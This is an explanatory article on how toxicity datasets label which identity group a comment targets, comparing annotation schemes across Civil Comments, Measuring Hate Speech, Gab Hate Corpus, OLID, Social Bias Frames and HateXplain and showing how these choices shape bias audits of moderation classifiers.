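# Labelling Which Identity Group an Online Comment Targets, and How the Labels Affect Bias Measurement

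## Toxicity datasets, identity labels and bias audits

A toxicity dataset is a collection of online comments that people have labelled as rude, abusive or acceptable. Companies use these datasets to train moderation software, and researchers use them to test it. Some datasets also include labels for which identity group (Muslims, women, gay people and so on) a comment mentions or attacks. These target labels matter most for checking whether moderation software treats groups differently. To find out whether it is harsher on comments about Muslims, an auditor first has to decide which comments are about Muslims, usually by relying on the answers of a few annotators who read each one.

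### From labels to flags

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that has offered Perspective, a free text-scoring service, since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. But in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise Jigsaw's instructions for letting annotators call a comment toxic if it meets either condition. Toxic comments also may not drive people away. In one experiment the paper cites, users spent less time on their social media feeds when toxic posts were removed. The label therefore records how a comment struck its annotators, but doesn't establish whether anyone would have left the discussion.

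Annotators disagree, so several of them rate each comment. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset whose annotators chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". VentureBeat reported that most comments had between 3 and 10 raters. The dataset stores the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, so 7 out of 10 gives 0.7. Testing a classifier requires a yes-or-no label, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* defines a comment as toxic if its score is 0.5 or higher.

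A toxicity classifier is a program that learns from many thousands of labelled comments which words and phrasings tend to go with the toxic label. It gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's research initiative, describes that score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic.

According to an explanation quoted in a GitHub discussion, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading for Perspective, because Jigsaw normalised its scores against an artificial collection, half toxic and half non-toxic, that does not resemble any real forum. Jigsaw also retrained the model without documenting every change, and the scores shifted. When researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to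 non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

To act on a score, someone must choose a decision threshold, the score at which the system flags a comment. The Coral Project's Talk, a comment system for newsrooms, uses 0.8 by default. Researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without giving a reason. The system may delete a flagged comment or hold it for a moderator to review before it appears. Either way, it can flag a comment that isn't toxic or miss one that is. The table illustrates both errors with invented counts for 1,000 comments, 80 of which are toxic.

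| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not toxic | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The 46 acceptable comments that the system flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all acceptable comments, 46 / 920, or 5%. The 20 toxic comments that the system missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 20 / 80, or 25%. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged comments that were acceptable, which is 46 / 106, or 43%. That share is much higher because acceptable comments are so much more common than toxic ones.

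Raising the threshold can only reduce false positives and increase false negatives; lowering it does the reverse. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call false positives over-moderation and false negatives under-moderation, and they found large differences between commercial services. On 50,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic, Google's Natural Language service flagged 58.4% of the acceptable comments and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones. Perspective flagged 3.3% of the acceptable comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones. Thresholds explain only part of that gap, since Google's scores were also much worse at separating toxic from acceptable comments.

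Neither rate shows whether errors are more common for comments about some groups than others. Suppose that 100 of the 920 acceptable comments in the table mention gay people, and that the system flags 20 of those 100. The false positive rate is 20% for those comments and about 3% for the other 820, a difference that the overall rate of 5% does not show. Bias audits check for such differences.

### Identity terms in the early classifiers

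The gap turned up in practice almost as soon as Perspective opened to the public. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) recounts a 2017 report by the technology site Engadget that the service gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity of 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Jigsaw's spokesperson replied that the company expected false positives while the tool improved, according to the report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Jigsaw later published its own examples in Vasserman's slides, *Conversation—AI*, where a naively trained model gives "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" 0.52, and a dictionary-style definition of a Muslim 0.46. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would flag only the festival sentence, while a site with a threshold of 0.5 would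 also flag the sentence about being transgender.

Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), explained this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They examined a classifier that they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. For "homosexual" the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%, for "muslim" 0.2% and 0.1%, and for "black" 0.7% and 0.6%. Because "gay" appeared mostly in toxic comments, the classifier associated the word itself with toxicity and gave harmless sentences that contained it higher toxicity scores.

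According to Google's account of the case for developers, Jigsaw checked its annotators' labels before release and found them correct. The problem was which comments the training set contained. Google's statement that a second check found most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender to be toxic looks too strong, at least for the Wikipedia data. About 9.6% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same share, their word counts imply that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, but only about 38% of those with "homosexual", 19% with "muslim" and 11% with "black". A classifier can evidently go wrong on a term when hostile uses are over-represented, even if they are well short of a majority.

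Dixon and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by adding harmless examples to the training data. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic (they had 1,000 such passages labelled, and 99.5% passed), and chose them to even out the balance of toxic and non-toxic examples for the worst-affected terms. They did this separately for each length of comment, because toxic comments tend to be short. For the test, they filled templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___" with about fifty identity terms to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The summed gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%, and general performance hardly changed. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not reduce the gaps, so the improvement came from the balancing. The rates still varied visibly from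 term to term.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguished a biased model from an unfair outcome. If a site deletes every comment that scores above the threshold, inflated scores for comments containing "gay" make it harder to discuss gay life there. If the site instead uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, comments containing the word may be published sooner, which disadvantages other commenters.

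These classifiers are no longer in use, and Perspective closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the error persists in other systems. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues covered five commercial services and found that they still often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) note in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that developers of generative AI now put similar filters around their models. In the tests of *Safety-Flag* (2026), two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents, while a third, Gemma-2-9B, did not. The audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that filters over-flagged mentions of transgender people,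 women and Central Americans in particular. The people consulted for that audit would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged.

### Why auditors needed labels on real comments

With template sentences, an auditor already knows which group each sentence is about, because the auditor chose it. But people commenting on news sites don't write in templates, so a classifier that handles "I am a gay person, ask me anything" correctly may still misclassify an angry, rambling paragraph about a court ruling.

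An easy way to sort real comments by identity group is to search them for words on a list. This misses phrases such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", both examples from Borkan and colleagues, and it picks up "white" and "black" in sentences about paint. Borkan and colleagues instead had people read each comment and select from a set list the genders, religions, races and other identities it referred to.

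The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform by a Portland startup called Civil that crowdsourced comment moderation, according to Nieman Lab. About 50 English-language news sites used the platform between 2015 and 2017. When it shut down, its owners left the public comments in an open archive for researchers, according to the dataset's TensorFlow documentation. The news site Civil Beat was among the customers that had to find a replacement, and it moved to Talk (*We Have a New System for Reader Comments*, 2017). Jigsaw labelled 1.8 million of the archived comments for toxicity and about 450,000 of those for identity. It then based a public competition on the data, which drew more than 3,000 teams.

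The skew that Dixon and colleagues had found on Wikipedia also appeared in the news comments. Annotators labelled 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 14% of those that mentioned women. Borkan and colleagues also tested Jigsaw's remedy by comparing Perspective's first toxicity model with a later version trained on rebalanced data. The later version did clearly better on template sentences and on short real comments, but the two differed much less on real comments of all lengths, so a test on templates alone would have overstated the improvement.

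### From a question to an audit finding

Seven steps lead from an annotator's screen to a claim such as "this system over-moderates comments about gay people". One comment from the Jigsaw data can be followed through them. It appears in Tencent Cloud's *Kaggle*, a walkthrough of the competition, begins "Continue to stand strong LGBT community", and has a toxicity score of 0.0.

1. Annotators get a question about which groups the comment refers to, with a list of options.
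2. Each annotator answers alone, and the answers differ.
3. The dataset's makers turn the answers into a targeting score for each group, here the share of annotators who chose it. This comment has 0.8 for gay or lesbian, 0.6 for bisexual and 0.3 for transgender.
4. The auditor picks a membership cutoff, the targeting score at which a comment counts as belonging to a group. Suppose it is 0.5.
5. Comments at or above the cutoff form the group's subgroup, and all the others form the background. This one joins the gay or lesbian subgroup and the bisexual subgroup, but not the transgender one. Membership depends on whom the text mentions; who wrote it plays no part.
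6. The auditor computes a bias metric, for instance the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the background's, or a measure that compares the scores without fixing any threshold.
7. The auditor compares the groups and reports a finding.

People often set both the membership cutoff in step 4 and the decision threshold at 0.5, but the two apply to different scores. The auditor sets the cutoff, which applies to annotators' answers about the group. Whoever runs the comment section sets the threshold, which applies to the classifier's toxicity score. Suppose a classifier gives the LGBT comment a score of 0.65. A site with a threshold of 0.8 publishes it, while a site with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. That flag is a false positive, since no annotator found the comment toxic. With the cutoff at 0.5, the mistake raises the false positive rates for gay or lesbian people and for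 bisexual people, but does not change the rate for transgender people.

If the auditor lowers the cutoff to 0.3, the comment enters the transgender subgroup and the same mistake counts there too. The audit result for transgender people may then change, even though the classifier and the site's threshold have not. Borkan and colleagues, whose metrics assume a test set with reliable labels for every group, warn that this assumption "is significant and doesn't hold in all use cases".

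## What counts as targeting an identity group

A comment can refer kindly to a group, insult one person who belongs to it, or insult everyone in it. Dataset builders disagree about which of these to record, and they use "target" for all of them. The difference starts with the question annotators are asked, and it determines which comments an auditor will later find in the subgroup for each identity.

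### Questions about mention

For the Civil Comments data, Borkan and colleagues asked raters questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and had them choose from a fixed list. These questions are not about hostility. A greeting to a Muslim neighbour and a rant against Islam would both get the Muslim label, so the label is evidence that a comment mentions a group but not that it attacks the group.

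The options covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Raters had no option for nationality, age, occupation or political party, so a comment about pensioners or police officers could end up without an identity label. Borkan and colleagues kept the list short to balance coverage against raters' accuracy and the need for enough examples of each group.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus holds 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. Its annotators answered a looser question, reproduced in *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022): is the comment "directed at or about any individuals or groups based on" race or ethnicity, religion, national origin or citizenship, gender, sexual orientation, age, disability or political identity? They could tick several categories and then chose narrower groups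 within each, such as Black or Asian under race.

A comment can be labelled with a group if it is either "directed at" the group, which suggests a recipient, or "about" it, which suggests only a topic. The corpus also ranges from supportive to genocidal speech, so Sachdeva and colleagues take "target" to mean the group a comment speaks to, in a hateful or a supportive way. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) counts a group as a target if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it, and reports only 48 comments in the whole corpus with no target. The choice of comments must explain part of that low number, but a question about hostility alone would have left the supportive comments without a target.

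The words "based on" require annotators to judge why a comment targets someone, which Civil Comments raters did not have to do. If a comment calls a Christian councillor a fool, for example, the annotator has to decide whether it insults him for being Christian or for how he voted.

### Labels that exist only for hostile comments

*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) presents 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for "hate-based rhetoric" by at least three annotators. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, annotators recorded a target only when they found the post hateful, so a friendly post about Muslims has an empty target field, just like a post about football.

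*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which has 14,100 tweets. Annotators first decided whether a tweet was offensive. If it was, they decided whether it was targeted or just swearing, and if it was targeted, whether the target was an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an issue. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), which describes a later competition using the same scheme, phrases these levels as questions, the third being "Who or what is the target of the offensive content?" Of OLID's 4,089 targeted tweets, annotators labelled 2,507 as individual, 1,152 as group and 430 as other.

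These labels don't name the targeted group, so nobody can use them to find the tweets about Muslims, for example. The "group" label also covers more than identity groups in the usual sense. Zampieri and colleagues define a group by ethnicity, gender, religion, politics "or other common characteristic", and one of their examples is a tweet asking what is wrong with "these idiots", which names no identity. An anti-gay insult aimed at one man, however, gets the "individual" label, along with thousands of ordinary personal insults.

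*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) also filters posts before the group question, but less strictly. Annotators read 44,671 posts and first judged whether each could be offensive to anyone. Those who saw possible offence then answered a question headed "Who is referred to/targeted by this post?", which separated offence to a group from an insult to an individual. Those who chose a group were then asked which identity group the post "referred to". The filter therefore concerns offence, but the group question is worded in terms of mention.

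Sap and colleagues also distinguish individual from group insults differently than OLID does. In their scheme, swearing at someone is an individual insult, but adding an anti-gay slur makes it group-related, even if it is aimed at one person. Implied hostility counts too. Their leading example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which they read as implying that women are less qualified. Annotators could write in groups that were not on the suggested list, and the finished data contains 1,414 different groups.

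Datasets also differ in which identities their definitions include. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) compares many of these definitions. Some give a closed list of groups, while others leave the list open with wording like "groups such as". One definition in the paper's table lists gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, then adds any "facet of identity".

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) still used the gated design in *ParsHate*, where annotators marked targets only for the hateful tweets in a set of 10,000 Persian tweets. They borrowed most of their categories from the Gab Hate Corpus and added occupation, because Persian users often attack people for their jobs. None of their seven categories is specific to sexual orientation, and one of their examples, a tweet abusing gay people, is labelled "Ethnicity". An auditor who searched the dataset by category would not find that tweet where they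 expected.

### One label, several descriptions

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators classed each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The paper describes the target label in three ways. In the summary, the target is the community that has been "the victim" of the speech. In the introduction, annotators select the communities "mentioned in the post". In the section on annotation, they decide which groups the hateful or offensive speech "is targeting". Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* has a fourth description, the communities "present in the post".

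The versions will often give the same answer for a hateful post, but they differ for a normal post that mentions a group, because that post has no victim. One Gab post in the copy hosted by Hugging Face supports gay rights but objects to engineering "a gayer population". Two of its three annotators called it normal but still chose "Homosexual" as the target. The third chose the same target but called the post offensive.

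Mathew and colleagues rely on that reading when they measure bias, because they use the metrics of Borkan and colleagues, which require "normal posts that mention the community". If annotators had followed the victim wording strictly, there would be no such posts to use.

### Where an attack on a group begins

A dataset that records only attacks still needs rules for what counts as an attack on a group. *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) sets out unusually full rules. Five annotators labelled 798 OLID tweets that an earlier project had marked as abusive but free of slurs and profanity. They classified each tweet as identity abuse, other abuse or no abuse, and named the group only for identity abuse.

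An insult to one member of a group is not identity abuse under these rules. Naming Donald Trump does not count as a reference to Republicans, although "Trumpsters" counts as one to his supporters. Criticizing a belief or policy, as in "Gun control is stupid," is not identity abuse either. Criticizing the people who hold the belief is identity abuse, so calling supporters of gun control stupid would count.

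Identity here includes race, gender and nationality, but also professions, political parties, movements such as Black Lives Matter and MAGA, and the inhabitants of a city or state. It excludes companies and organisations such as the FBI, because their members do not necessarily identify with them. A group's name can count as abuse when someone uses it as a derogatory adjective, as in "leftist dictatorship", and a nickname can stand for the group, as "snowflake" does for liberals. Language that points out discrimination does not count as abuse.

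These rules keep personal quarrels and policy arguments out of the count, which helps researchers who study hostility to whole groups. They also exclude much that other researchers would call hate speech. Sachdeva and colleagues describe hate speech as targeting an individual or a group because of membership in an identity group. Abuse of one Muslim woman for being Muslim fits that description, but it is not identity abuse under the single-member rule, read literally.

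Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, use nearly the opposite rule for labelling Reddit comments. Their annotators marked whether the attacked person or group was part of the conversation, then chose categories based on the words used. Calling one user a "moron" counts as targeting disability, and a comment that calls someone a "dullard" and adds a gendered slur counts as targeting both disability and gender. This rule captures insults that draw on an identity, but it also labels much everyday rudeness as targeting disability.

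### Four comments under seven definitions

The table applies the written rules to four invented comments. Real annotators would not always agree on how to label them, and some cells depend on whether the annotator finds the comment hateful or offensive.

| | "Our Christian neighbours run a lovely food bank" | "That Christian councillor is a fool" | "Christian teaching on divorce is stupid" | "Liberals are fools" |
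|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Christian | Christian | Christian | None (no political option) |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Religion | Religion, if the insult seems to concern his faith | Unclear (a doctrine is not a person or group) | Political identity |
| Gab Hate Corpus | None | None, unless hateful | None, unless hateful | Political, if hateful |
| OLID | None | Individual | Other, if offensive | Group |
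| Social Bias Frames | Question not reached | None (insult to an individual) | Christian, if offensive | Liberals |
| HateXplain | Christian or none, depending on the wording followed | Christian or none | Christian or none | Others |
| Parent and colleagues | None | None | None | Liberals |

The comment about the food bank matters most for an audit of over-moderation. To measure the false positive rate for Christians, an auditor needs acceptable comments in the Christian subgroup. Civil Comments and Measuring Hate Speech include such comments. The Gab Hate Corpus labels a target only if the comment is hateful, so its Christian subgroup has hardly any acceptable comments.

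Mention labels have the opposite weakness when an auditor looks for missed attacks. A comment that calls people who hate Muslims scum is toxic and mentions Muslims, so it is counted in the toxic part of the Muslim subgroup in Civil Comments. If a system fails to flag it, the false negative rate for Muslims rises, although the comment doesn't attack Muslims. Missing the insult to the Christian councillor would similarly raise the rate for Christians. A high false negative rate in a mention-based subgroup therefore shows that the system misses toxic comments that mention the group, but it doesn't measure how many of those comments are hostile to the group.

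### Reading a mention as an attack

Each identity value in Civil Comments is the share of raters who ticked that group when asked which groups the comment referred to. This is easy to confuse with targeting. In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, an early study of the data, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) took the value to show "how explicitly a comment targeted a specific subgroup".

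Bikkanur and Zorian's reading implies that the comment "Continue to stand strong LGBT community" heavily targets gay people, because its value for gay or lesbian is 0.8, but the comment is a message of support. The values don't reliably measure how explicitly a comment mentions a group either. LGBT refers to transgender people as explicitly as to gay people, yet the transgender value is only 0.3 because fewer raters ticked that box.

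Bikkanur and Zorian based an experiment on this reading. They added up all the identity values for each comment and treated comments with a total below 0.25 as free of identity targeting. But a sum of shares has no clear meaning. For the LGBT comment, the values for gay or lesbian (0.8), bisexual (0.6) and transgender (0.3) alone add up to 1.7. If one of ten raters ticks three groups, the total is 0.3 and the comment is excluded from the identity-free set. If two of the ten tick the same single group, the total is 0.2 and the comment is included, although more raters saw a reference to identity.

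They then trained one model on the comments scoring below 0.25 and another on an equally large unfiltered mixture. The second was better at telling toxic comments from acceptable ones within seven of nine identity groups, and the two models tied on the other two. The study concludes that "subgroup bias" in the training data is necessary for accurate classification. But by its own counts, 106,084 of the 126,392 comments it treated as targeting a group, or 84%, were not toxic. The first model's training data therefore lacked ordinary discussion of identity groups as well as some abuse, so the experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that a classifier handles comments about a group better when it has been trained on some.

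### What goes wrong when researchers merge datasets

Researchers often combine datasets, or train on one and test on another, because attacks on any single group are scarce. This is difficult when the datasets define targeting differently. Sachdeva and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model on Measuring Hate Speech to predict which groups a comment targets and wanted to test it on the Gab Hate Corpus. The model had learned to label the group in friendly comments as well as hostile ones, but the Gab Hate Corpus leaves the target field empty for friendly posts. If the model labelled a friendly Gab post about women "gender", that reasonable prediction would count as a false positive.

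They therefore dropped every Gab post without a target label, which removed 72% of the corpus and cut the test set from 27,665 posts to 7,801. The remaining posts were all hateful, so the test could not measure how well the model recognises groups in harmless posts, which an audit of over-moderation depends on.

Dropping the posts doesn't fully reconcile the definitions. Take a Gab post that attacks Muslims over how they treat women. Annotators who recorded only the group under attack would choose religion, but the post is also about women. A model trained on "directed at or about" could fairly add gender, and the comparison would count that as a mistake. Sachdeva and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.62 for race and 0.40 for national origin on the Gab posts. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed and wrongly added labels lower it. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that mostly name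 their target outright, the scores were 0.93 and 0.94. Gab is a different platform with messier language, so the mismatch in definitions can explain only part of the drop, and how much is unclear from the scores.

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, merged Civil Comments, Social Bias Frames, Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain to build a separate collection of hate speech for each group. One of the researchers matched the labels by hand, treating "Caucasian" and "white people" as the same group and placing trans men within LGBTQ+ people. This makes the group names consistent, but it doesn't establish whether a comment attacks the group on its label. A comment that attacks Muslims in the name of defending women can have both labels in Civil Comments, so it could enter a collection of hate speech against women.

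Missing target labels are also a problem, because their different meanings can't be told apart once the files are merged. Yoder and colleagues drew their non-hateful examples from comments with either no target label or a label for the same group. In Civil Comments, a missing label can mean that raters saw no reference to a group or that they were never asked, since Jigsaw collected identity labels for only about a quarter of the comments. In Social Bias Frames, it can mean that the annotator saw no offence and so never reached the group question.

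An auditor who has mention labels can roughly identify attacks by keeping only the toxic comments, with the errors already described. Getting mention labels from attack labels requires new annotation, because datasets like the Gab Hate Corpus don't record which groups the harmless posts mention.

### Black women, or Black people and women

Annotators in most of these datasets may choose more than one group, which creates another ambiguity. "Black women wait longer at this clinic" is about people who are both Black and female. This is an intersectional target, one group defined by two identities at once. "Black patients and women wait longer at this clinic" is about two groups that overlap. In Measuring Hate Speech, both sentences would get the labels Black under race and women under gender, and Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cannot be used to distinguish such cases.

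In the Hugging Face copy of HateXplain, two annotators labelled an abusive tweet about "white girls" as targeting both women and Caucasians, while the third chose only Caucasians. Mathew and colleagues keep any group that at least two of three annotators chose, so the tweet counts for both groups, but the labels don't record that the abuse was aimed at the combination. Yoder and colleagues likewise assigned "Chinese women" to both Asian people and women when they merged their datasets.

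Parent and colleagues ignore most adjectives when they name the target, so they label "Christian conservatives" as conservatives and lose the religious identity. Applied literally, this rule would label an insult to Black women as targeting only women, and an auditor measuring hostility to Black people would miss it.

An auditor may try to recover the combination by taking the comments in both the Black subgroup and the women subgroup. That overlap would include both clinic sentences, and any error rate computed from it would mix comments about Black women with comments that merely mention the two groups together. Averaged answers are also ambiguous. If five of a comment's ten raters ticked Black and five ticked women, the same five may have ticked both boxes, or a different five may have ticked each. The individual answers would resolve this, but they wouldn't distinguish the clinic sentences,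 since a careful rater would tick both boxes for each sentence. Only a different question can do that, and Sachdeva and colleagues call for one that asks annotators directly about combined groups. They point to a Portuguese dataset from 2019 whose hierarchy of labels includes such groups.

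## How the labels are collected

A target label depends on the wording of the question, but also on how comments are selected, how annotators are recruited and what they see beside the text. Civil Comments and Measuring Hate Speech both label friendly comments as well as hostile ones, but most of these steps differed between them.

### Tick boxes in Civil Comments

Jigsaw recruited its raters through Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform that Appen later bought. In the identity task, raters read a comment and answered a question for each category of identity, ticking every option that applied. In the list that Borkan and colleagues print, every category had an "other" box as well as these named options:

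| Category | Named options |
|---|---|
| Religion | Atheist, Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, Latino, white |
| Gender | Female, male, transgender |
| Sexual orientation | Bisexual, heterosexual, homosexual |
| Disability | Psychiatric (including mental illness), physical, intellectual (including learning disabilities) |

The printed list omits Asian, apparently by oversight, since the released data has a column for it and Borkan and colleagues report results for Asian people. Including Asian and the "other" boxes, there are 24 identities. The release has only a number for each "other" box, so comments about Sikhs and comments about Jains both fall under "other religion", and nobody can separate them using the labels.

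According to the TensorFlow documentation, raters saw each comment without the comment it replied to. The reply "send them all home" is about Muslims when it is posted under a comment about Muslims, but a rater who sees only the reply has no reason to select the Muslim label. A later project had raters judge 9,969 of the comments while also showing them the earlier comment. That subset has new toxicity labels but no identity labels.

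*Bias Discovery Within Human Raters* (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the individual answers that Jigsaw published alongside the averages. Up to ten people rated most comments. The identity file holds 2,597,365 responses from 4,592 raters on 405,159 comments, or about 6.4 raters per comment, compared with 8.8 for toxicity. The number of identity raters varies a good deal between comments. Among those quoted in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, 2022), some had four, one had six and one had ten. One rater's tick counts for 0.25 in a comment with four raters and 0.1 in a comment with ten.

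A few comments had hundreds or thousands of raters. Jigsaw attributed this to "sampling and strategies used to enforce rater accuracy", which Marchiori Manerba and colleagues found vague. These were most likely test comments. Crowdsourcing platforms let customers mix in questions with known answers to catch careless raters, and a question that every rater has to pass would collect answers very quickly. If so, the test comments raise the average, and an ordinary comment had somewhat fewer than 6.4 identity raters.

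### Which comments got identity labels

Published descriptions put the dataset at 1.8 million or 2 million comments, and the part with identity labels at 405,000 or 450,000. The figures differ because they cover different parts of the same release, which TensorFlow's documentation lists separately.

| Part of the release | Comments with toxicity labels | Of these, with identity labels |
|---|---|---|
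| Training | 1,804,874 | 405,130 |
| Validation | 97,320 | 21,293 |
| Test | 97,320 | 21,577 |
| Total | 1,999,514 | 448,000 |

Borkan and colleagues report 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity, a total from the training part, and 450,000 labelled for identity, a total that fits only the whole release. Their subgroup counts also come from the training part. They report 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, while Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, count 2,759 across the whole release. About 78% of the comments have no identity label, whether the share is calculated for the training part or the whole release. No annotator was asked which identities these comments mention, so an auditor who includes them in the background comparison group also includes an unknown number of comments about gay people,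 Muslims and other identity groups.

According to Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, Jigsaw chose the 448,000 comments by taking a random sample of about 250,000, then using model predictions and word matching to find roughly 250,000 more that were likely to mention an identity. (The two samples add up to more than 448,000, and overlap between them may explain some of the difference.) The models were trained on earlier rounds of identity labelling. Borkan and colleagues say this targeted selection was meant to ensure that raters saw identity content often. Even so, only 2,759 of the labelled comments, or 0.6%, are about transgender people.

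Without preselection, several subgroups would be too small to audit. But preselection also changes what the subgroups contain, because models and word lists find some references more easily than others. Suppose that the two million comments include 20,000 about gay people, of which 16,000 use a word such as "gay" and 4,000 refer to them only indirectly. A random sample of 250,000, one comment in eight, would include about 2,000 explicit references and 500 indirect ones. Suppose the models then find half of the remaining explicit references but only one in twenty of the remaining indirect ones. The labelled set would then contain 9,000 explicit references and 675 indirect ones. Indirect references would make up about 7% of the subgroup, compared with 20% of the comments about gay people on the site.

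Those numbers are invented, and the real proportions are unknown, but the direction of the shift matters to an auditor. A classifier that has learned to react to the word "gay" makes its false positives on comments that contain it, so a subgroup with too many explicit references will tend to overstate over-moderation. Classifiers can easily miss abuse that never names its target, so if the subgroup has too little of it, under-moderation will look milder than it is.

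An auditor could avoid the problem by using only the random half of the sample, or by weighting the two halves differently. The TensorFlow release has no field recording which half a comment came from, so its users can do neither. For the same reason, nobody can use the labelled set to estimate how often people commenting on news sites mention Muslims.

### The survey behind Measuring Hate Speech

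Measuring Hate Speech also used preselected comments, but its researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, kept a way to correct for the preselection. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) reports that they collected comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube between March and August 2019. They estimated that less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so a random sample would have contained very little of it.

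The researchers had people label 4,000 pilot comments, then used the labels to train one model to estimate whether a comment referred to an identity group and another to estimate how hateful it was. They sorted the remaining comments into five bins by these scores. They oversampled comments that seemed to refer to a group and had either low or high hate scores, and undersampled comments that seemed irrelevant or neutral. As a result, the acceptable comments in the corpus lean towards messages of support and replies to hate speech. Ordinary remarks that mention a group in passing are rarer in the corpus than they are online, but a bias audit needs such remarks to test for over-moderation.

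Every comment had a nonzero chance of being selected, so anyone who knows those chances can weight the sample to bring it closer to the original mix. For example, a comment from a bin sampled at ten times the normal rate would count a tenth as much.

The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker got a batch of 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes to finish and paid $7. Twenty of the comments were new, and each of those went into four batches so that four people would rate it. The other six came from a small reference set that the researchers reused across all the batches to compare how strict the workers were.

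Workers first rated each comment's overall sentiment, then answered the question about targets. Those who chose "none of the above" skipped most of the remaining questions. Those who chose a group answered a follow-up question about subgroups, then rated the comment on the other items, such as whether it insulted or dehumanised people. Workers who ticked race or ethnicity chose from seven named groups, including Black, Middle Eastern and non-Hispanic white, or wrote in another. The gender options included separate boxes for transgender men and transgender women. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva et al., 2022) reports 42 subgroups under the eight main groups.

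The follow-up questions make the labels more detailed than those in Civil Comments, but they also lose some answers. Workers who don't tick race never see the box for Black. If 80% of workers tick race for a comment and 90% of those tick Black, the share for Black is 72%, even if every worker who reached the second question took it seriously. Choosing "none of the above" skips the follow-up questions, which gives workers paid by the batch a reason to choose it. This probably did little harm to the public data, since *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* reports that hardly any comments there lack a target.

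The full corpus has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. The researchers then removed annotators whose ratings were too erratic or who did not identify targets satisfactorily. Sachdeva and colleagues report that this left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments, a loss of about a quarter of the annotators and a fifth of the comments. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports 135,556 labels in this public version, or 3.4 per comment. The 70 reference comments raise that average because each has more than 200 annotations, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026). Without them, the average falls to about three. The plan was for four ratings per comment, but a target label in the public data often comes from three people or fewer.

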